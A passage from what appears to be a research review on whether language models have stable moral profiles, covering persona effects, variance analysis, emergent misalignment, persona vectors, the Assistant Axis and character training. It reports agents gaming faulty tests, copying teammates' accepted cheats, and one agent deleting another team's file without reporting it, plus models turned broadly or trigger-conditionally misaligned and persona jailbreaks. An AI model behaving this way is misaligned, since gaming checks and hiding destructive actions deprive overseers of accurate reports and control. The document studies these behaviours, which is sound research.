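The models' ranking by severity also changed with the story. Gemma was the most lenient of the four after a pleasant story and the harshest after an unpleasant one. With only four models, this proves little about rank-order stability in general, but it counts against the idea that severity is a simple trait.

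The models in the second test may instead have been portraying someone who had just had a horrible time at a train station. The story described "your" experience and was in the system prompt, where operators normally tell a model who it is. If the models were playing that person, the result is another case of persona prompts changing a model's answers. One of Qwen3's reasoning traces fits this interpretation. The model considered how an unpleasant roommate might affect the user's mood and hence the user's decision, so it seems to have been predicting what such a person would do. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't consistently help.

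In a third test, on posts from the same Reddit forum, Shaw and colleagues used a classifier to detect which of the five moral foundations the models appealed to when explaining their verdicts. The stories shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points but had no significant effect on the foundations. This stability may come from the posts, because a model judging a broken promise will bring up loyalty whichever side it takes. Before concluding that the models kept a stable moral profile and only varied in how they applied it, researchers would need to show that different models appeal to different foundations on the same posts, and keep doing so on new ones.

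Some changes of context have little effect. Harry and colleagues asked three models value-laden questions on behalf of users with six psychological profiles, and the models answered in nearly the same way for every profile. The researchers describe this as a fault, because a good adviser would speak differently to a panicking student than to a confident one.

### Splitting the variance

Studies like these measure one influence at a time. To compare the influence of the respondent with that of the situation, a researcher can split each observed behavior into parts:

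behavior = overall average + respondent + situation + (respondent × situation) + chance.

The respondent term measures how far a respondent's average is from everyone else's, and the situation term measures how far a situation shifts everyone's responses. The product term, or interaction, covers whatever is specific to one respondent in one situation.

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) estimated such a split with a situational judgment test, which employers use to see how applicants would handle problems at work. Psychologists wrote 20 police scenarios, each with one reasonable response for each of six personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and GPT-4.1 produced many variants. The researchers then created fictional police officers of eight types, including a "Problem Solver" and an "Avoider", and had models choose responses as each of them.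 The main results come from one small model, Gemma 3 4B.

The scenario explained 38.9 percent of the variance in the choices, while the persona's average effect explained only 3.8 percent. The second figure does not include any interaction between persona and scenario.

Such an interaction could account for all the systematic variation in responses. Suppose Officer A chooses the tough response 80 percent of the time with suspects and 20 percent with colleagues, and Officer B does the reverse. Each officer is tough half the time on average, and each scenario draws a tough response half the time, so the respondent and situation terms are both zero. Yet anyone who knows which officer is responding and whether the scenario involves a suspect or a colleague can predict the response fairly well.

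The split leaves 57.3 percent of the variance unexplained, and it is unknown how much of this is interaction between officer and scenario. Yost and colleagues argue that the unexplained variance isn't random noise, because only 5.3 percent of responses were ties, and suggest that it contains further structure. They also found that each persona's trait scores hardly changed when they repeated the test. But those scores are totals over many choices, and by the Spearman–Brown formula a total can be very reliable even when single choices are noisy. Running each combination of officer and scenario many times would separate interaction from chance.

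Agreeableness scores based on the choices correlated at 0.70 with results on a benchmark of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for scores from a questionnaire. A sample of choices may therefore predict other performance better than a self-description does. But the study compares characters that a model plays, and we can't use a small persona effect on one model to judge how much it matters which model someone chooses.

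### Cheating alone and in company

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. AI agents often work on tasks with an automatic check, and they can sometimes pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models did this, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

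The gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates is far too large to be due to chance. In the worst case for reliability, a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, so 25 scenarios give only 25 observations. The standard error of a 62.8 percent rate would then be about 10 points, and the two models differ by 62 points. The order of models with closer scores is much less certain.

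Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average, but a very low or very high average rules some of them out. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 20 percentage points, so it can't have cheated in more than a fifth of the runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least sometimes in 16 or more scenarios. Both models were therefore consistent across much of the test, Astra in honesty and Flash in cheating. A score of 8.0 percent is harder to interpret, since it could come from occasional cheating in every scenario or constant cheating in two.

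Such results may suggest that a model that cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause worse trouble when a lot is, an inference Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This inference applies the trait view to conduct, and an average over one set of scenarios can't confirm it. Gray Swan could partly test it by ranking the models separately on the milder and the more serious scenarios and checking whether the rankings agree.

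An agent's situation can override its usual habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. The programming tasks included a faulty test, which the agents were told not to exploit and could report instead. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In the same team experiment, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

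Seeing an accepted cheat may also lead an agent to conclude that the real rules are looser than the written ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". The effect also lasted beyond the original task. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

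The two sets of results are compatible. A model can cheat much less often than other models across 25 scenarios and still cheat almost every time in a twenty-sixth if that scenario includes a dishonest colleague. The averages are useful for choosing between models, but someone predicting what an agent will do on a particular occasion should look at what its teammates have been doing.

Models also differ in how they respond to others' cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat accepted, while other models were, according to Newsroom America's summary, considerably more susceptible. In the formula above, this difference is part of the interaction term, and a single rate of cheating would not capture it.

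### If–then profiles

Mischel came to think that personality lies in the interaction between person and situation. In 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what stays constant in a person is a pattern of if–then rules. Their evidence included observations of children at a summer camp. Two boys might be equally aggressive overall, but one lashed out when other children teased him and the other when an adult told him off. Each boy's pattern tended to recur over the summer. An observer who recorded only how aggressive the boys were, and not what provoked them, would find them alike on average and erratic from one hour to the next.

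This suggests that a language model's moral profile might vary with the setting in a consistent way, which would fall between having a single profile and having none. A model might give authority a lot of weight when an operator has issued an instruction, little when an employee asks for advice about a manager, and a moderate amount when it is grading an essay. A single authority score could predict the model's conduct badly in all three settings, even though the conduct followed a fixed pattern.

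Unlike rival accounts, an if–then profile predicts that a model's pattern will recur in new examples of the same kind of situation. If it doesn't recur, the interaction between model and situation was chance. Gemma, for example, should again be the harshest of Shaw and colleagues' four models after a new unpleasant story, and Claude Opus 5.5 should still report faulty tests when its teammates cheat in some new way.

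Small samples make it easy to mistake chance for a real difference between models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, with one run for each combination, or 1,518 runs in total. Strict warnings against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning. These exceptions may reflect a real if–then difference between models, but each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra instance of cheating raises its rate by more than four points. The result needs to be repeated before it is used to build a profile of those four models.

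The number of possible situations makes a full moral profile hard to measure. If five yes-or-no features of a situation matter, such as whether a teammate has cheated and whether the agent has received a warning, there are 32 combinations to test. Measuring a rate to within a standard error of 10 percentage points takes up to 25 runs per combination, so a full profile takes up to 800 runs per model. With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations and up to 25,600 runs.

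The task becomes manageable if the features act separately. The researcher can then estimate one effect per feature and add them up on the log-odds scale:

log odds of cheating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In Vaid's team experiment, the change from 4 to 94 percent corresponds to adding 5.9. In Kouremetis's study, the drop from 33.0 to 8.5 percent corresponds to subtracting 1.7. If both effects applied to one agent, the equation would predict that an agent that has seen an accepted cheat and then receives a strict warning will cheat about 75 percent of the time. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so nobody should rely on this result, but it shows what a useful profile does. It predicts behavior in a combination of circumstances that no one has tested.

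A profile that can't predict behavior in new settings is just a list of past behaviors. If every setting has to be measured separately, "defers to authority when grading history essays but not chemistry reports" records two results without explaining them. Doris's narrow traits have the same problem if they are too narrow. Researchers can check for it by estimating a profile from, say, 20 scenarios and using it to predict each model's behavior in five others. The predictions must be more accurate than a simple guess that combines the model's own average with the average of all models in that scenario. If they aren't, the if–then rules add nothing to a ranking of models and a ranking of situations.

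Buyers who want a model for a single purpose may not need a moral profile. Shaw and colleagues recommend evaluating models on realistic tasks and not assuming that good conduct in one carries over to another. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' letters can test it on such letters, including some angry ones. A general profile is useful for situations that nobody thought to test, but an if–then rule from a narrow sample is also most likely to fail in those situations.

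## Does training give a model one character?

If a model follows if–then rules about when to obey or cheat, it learned them in training. Developers might therefore be able to train a steadier moral profile into a model, or might damage one by accident. Researchers have tested both possibilities. They have also looked for signs of character inside the network, so that they don't have to rely on the model's self-reports.

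### Insecure code and the Assistant's character

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they trained chat models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The models gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, so most answers were still normal. When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

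Marks and colleagues explain this by asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that request. They predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. In one of their examples, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. If c is a possible character for the Assistant, x is a request and y is the reply in the training data, then

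P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99 percent chance of being honest and a 1 percent chance of being a saboteur. An honest Assistant leaves a serious flaw in 1 percent of its programs, and a saboteur does so in 50 percent. One flawed program raises the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. But if the user asks for flawed code, both would supply it about equally often, so the probabilities hardly change.

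In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it before testing. The models still learned the narrow behavior but showed much less emergent misalignment. A similarly worded prompt about writing code that didn't mention any flaws had no such effect.

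This result fits the persona view well, but Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't need characters. Training changes a model more when the model gives the data a low probability, and a prompt that announces bad behavior makes the bad replies more probable. The model may then learn to behave badly only when something in the prompt calls for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern after inoculation, and also after researchers diluted the bad data with harmless data or trained the model on good conduct afterward. The models looked safe in standard tests but were broadly misaligned when a prompt contained the right trigger. Their profile is if–then, and a questionnaire without the trigger would miss the misalignment.

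### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They gave six open models harmful training, in 12 model-dataset combinations, and had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers to 822 user prompts for evil. Before the training, they measured how far each model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer that gave the best result, so it overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that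 a model's internal activity before training predicts how aligned its answers will be afterward.

Li and colleagues then used a system prompt to tell four of the original models to be evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil character. But that average combines 0.69 for Gemma 3 27B with −0.66 for Olmo 3.1 32B, and Olmo's correlation after harmful training was almost the same, at −0.65. A prompted villain may also be a shallow role, like the Voldemort who still refused harmful requests, and a poor substitute for a character that training has changed.

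Their experiment on format is harder for the persona view to explain. Bad medical advice is the same evidence of a bad character whether it appears in a chat or inside a computer function, yet across their datasets the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that training on harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on requests and replies made from the same documents did. The persona view can explain this result, because a document written by someone else isn't evidence about the Assistant. Li and colleagues can also explain it, because requests and replies look more like the test questions than the documents do.

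To separate the two accounts, researchers need to vary the implied character while keeping the distance between the prompts and the training data constant. They could train two copies of a model on the same code, adding a line that gives an innocent purpose to one set of data, and compare the copies on prompts equally far from both sets. If the persona view is right, the innocent purpose should reduce misalignment at every distance. Nadaf ran part of this test on Qwen2.5-14B. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7 percent more strongly than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. After full training, though, the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time and the insecure versions 1.8 to 5.2 percent, the reverse of what the persona view predicts. The effect that Betley and colleagues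 found may depend on the model.

Whichever account is right, the resulting models misbehave inconsistently. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, making 200 versions of each. A question's average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions, depending on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models could repeatedly become misaligned and then realigned as the training data changed.

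### The moral profile after harmful training

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray distinct people, an effect they call persona-model collapse. Their evidence includes the MFQ results for 100 personas, where training on insecure code raised susceptibility and lowered robustness. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the same models' ordinary answers to eight open questions.

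| Model | Alignment before | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code | Coherence after secure code | Coherence after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Both Qwen models became much less coherent even after training on secure code, so general damage could explain many of the changes in their questionnaire answers. GPT-4o is a better test because it stayed coherent. After training on insecure code, its ratings of the same item as the same persona varied by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none before either. It could still follow instructions, and it made no mistakes in 300 trials of looking up numbers in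 a table.

Costa and Vicente also gave the models the MFQ without a persona prompt. After training on insecure code, most of them scored high on all five foundations. When the original models played eight toxic characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer, their care and fairness scores dropped. The Assistant trained on insecure code therefore doesn't answer like any of these characters, which counts against the idea that the training simply replaced it with a villain.

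A simpler explanation is that the altered models give high ratings to everything, which the MFQ can't detect. The Big Five questionnaire could, but Costa and Vicente used it only with persona prompts. Either way, a model can score high on care while giving harmful answers in conversation, so anyone who used the MFQ to check for this kind of damage would be misled.

### How a direction can stand for a trait

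Researchers can avoid questionnaires by looking at a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a token. Each layer of Qwen2.5-14B produces 5,120 of them per token. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of raising some numbers and lowering others.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers record activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, and subtract the averages:

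v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

For example, a network with only two activations might average (5, 2) when it is sarcastic and (2, 2) when it is sincere. The difference, v, is (3, 0), so only the first number distinguishes sarcasm from sincerity. A new reply with activations of (4, 7) is toward the sarcastic end because its first number is closer to 5 than to 2, and the 7 doesn't affect this. Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing its behavior by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes.

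Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to make persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). It compares, for example, the model's activations under an evil system prompt and a kind one. They found that the further a model moved along a persona vector during training, the more strongly it showed the trait afterward (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026). They also proposed checking datasets against the vectors to catch harmful ones before training. Some harmful datasets look innocent. Even training on math problems with invalid solutions made models more evil.

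Such a measurement can track a change in character that a self-report might miss, but a direction found in one case may not work in another. Li and colleagues trained Olmo on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.3 percent. Removing the same direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised that copy's rate to 15.3 percent, so "evil" may not have a single representation inside the network.

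Nadaf's results suggest that a model has much of this structure before any harmful training. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies with a prompt that called the speaker reckless and with one that called the speaker careful, then extracted the directions that separated the two cases. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the model without that training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a general picture of a reckless speaker helps the bad behavior spread. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented the model from portraying any bad adviser.

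### Holding a model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues compared the default Assistant character with other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role and searched for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles.

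The axis partly exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. This supports the persona view's claim that post-training refines a character the model could already portray.

To test what moves a model away from the Assistant persona, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models close to the persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience caused drift.

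The drift may be less gradual than the word suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply. A user who returned to a coding question might therefore get the Assistant back at once. But later messages depend on earlier ones, so a conversation can keep a model away from the Assistant for a long time.

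Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it for help with something harmful, such as a ransomware attack. Qwen tended to help more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant, though the relationship was moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen helped more often as the demon. The axis therefore shows whether a model has moved away from the Assistant, but not what values its new character has.

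They then tried holding the models in place. If h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum, their rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds three units of v. It changes nothing when h·v is already above 5. Applying the rule to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a persona to get around a model's restrictions) by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without the rule, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent cut would still leave a rate of 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

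Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Their axis could help settle whether a change in moral scores is a change of character. Researchers could give a model the MFQ once after a chat about jokes and once after a chat about grammar, with and without the rule that holds the model near the Assistant. If the rule removed the difference in scores, that would be the independent evidence the persona view has lacked. If the scores still differed, the Assistant's own profile would be unstable.

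### Knowing a value and acting on it

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts directly in seven base models and their instruction-trained versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they used about 200 short scenarios to find a direction that separates it from other content. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In every base model, posts about each of the five foundations differed from the comparison posts along that foundation's direction, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The two groups of posts still overlapped substantially.

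These directions existed before post-training, which made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller features, some of which responded to specific concepts such as physical suffering. The features matched the moral directions most closely in the middle layers of the Llama models, but near the beginning and end of Qwen2.5 7B.

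Steering along the directions changed the models' answers to a newer version of the MFQ. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering also changed the models' answers about personal values and political ideology. So models use these representations when they fill in questionnaires, and the scores aren't just noise.

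But a model can represent authority without being disposed to respect it. A model that predicts human writing has to understand trust to write a con artist or a victim. All five concepts appear in base models, before an Assistant has been trained, which suggests that they are part of what a model knows about people. Steering shows that these representations can affect a model's output, but not how the model usually behaves when it isn't steered.

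Yu and colleagues measured the effects of steering only on questionnaires and a test of general knowledge. To learn about dispositions, researchers could steer a model further along the authority direction and see whether its advice favors managers more often, or whether an agent obeys a questionable order. They could also test, without steering, whether models whose activations lie further along that direction when giving advice also defer more in other situations.

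### Training a character on purpose

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use character training, a form of post-training that shapes the Assistant's values and manner, but haven't published all the details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open version and used it to give Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious assistants.

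The method starts with a constitution, about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model answers prompts given the constitution, a smaller model answers the same prompts without it, and training teaches the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers. In the last stage, the smaller model writes 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

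Maiya and colleagues inferred models' preferences from their replies rather than from self-reports. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice, and a second model judged from the reply which trait it had chosen. They used 25,000 replies to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Training can therefore give quite different models similar preferences.

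They also tried to break the characters by telling the models to forget any role-play and answer as their true selves. Characters set by a system prompt often gave way to the usual helpful assistant, while trained ones held up best on average. In another test, a trained model continued a conversation that the original model had begun in its ordinary voice, and a classifier then tried to identify the character. A higher score, up to a maximum of 1, meant that the character had survived better. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 without the last stage of training and from 0.86 to 0.95 with it.

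This doesn't show that the traits would survive a persona prompt. Telling a loving model to drop its act is very different from telling it to be a ruthless soldier, which nobody tried. The traits also mostly concern how the model talks. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and caring versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. A classifier can tell those replies apart even though the models made the same choice.

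The malicious character provides some evidence that training affects the content of a model's answers. Its constitution called for advice that sounds helpful but misleads, and after training, all three models scored 8 to 19 points lower on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Some of that drop may be a side effect of training, because Qwen's score also fell by about seven points with two well-meaning characters. All three models were small, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test them as agents.

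### Stability depends on training

The same starting model can develop a more or less stable character depending on how developers train it further, which fits the differences in robustness between model families and the steadier self-reports after post-training. Even training on harmless, secure code made the models in Costa and Vicente's study much less robust, so a model's published moral scores may no longer apply after a company customizes it.

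None of these experiments produced a model whose moral priorities hold across roles and predict its choices. Researchers could try to make one by training several copies of a model on constitutions that differ only in how much weight they give to authority. This would avoid a weakness of the study by Jung and colleagues, whose models gave such similar advice that there was little variation to predict. The researchers would know in advance how the copies should rank in the weight they give to authority, and could check for that ranking in questionnaires, advice and agent tasks. If the ranking held everywhere, including when every copy played a soldier, training would have produced a trait in the strong sense. If it held only without a persona prompt, the trait would belong to the Assistant character.
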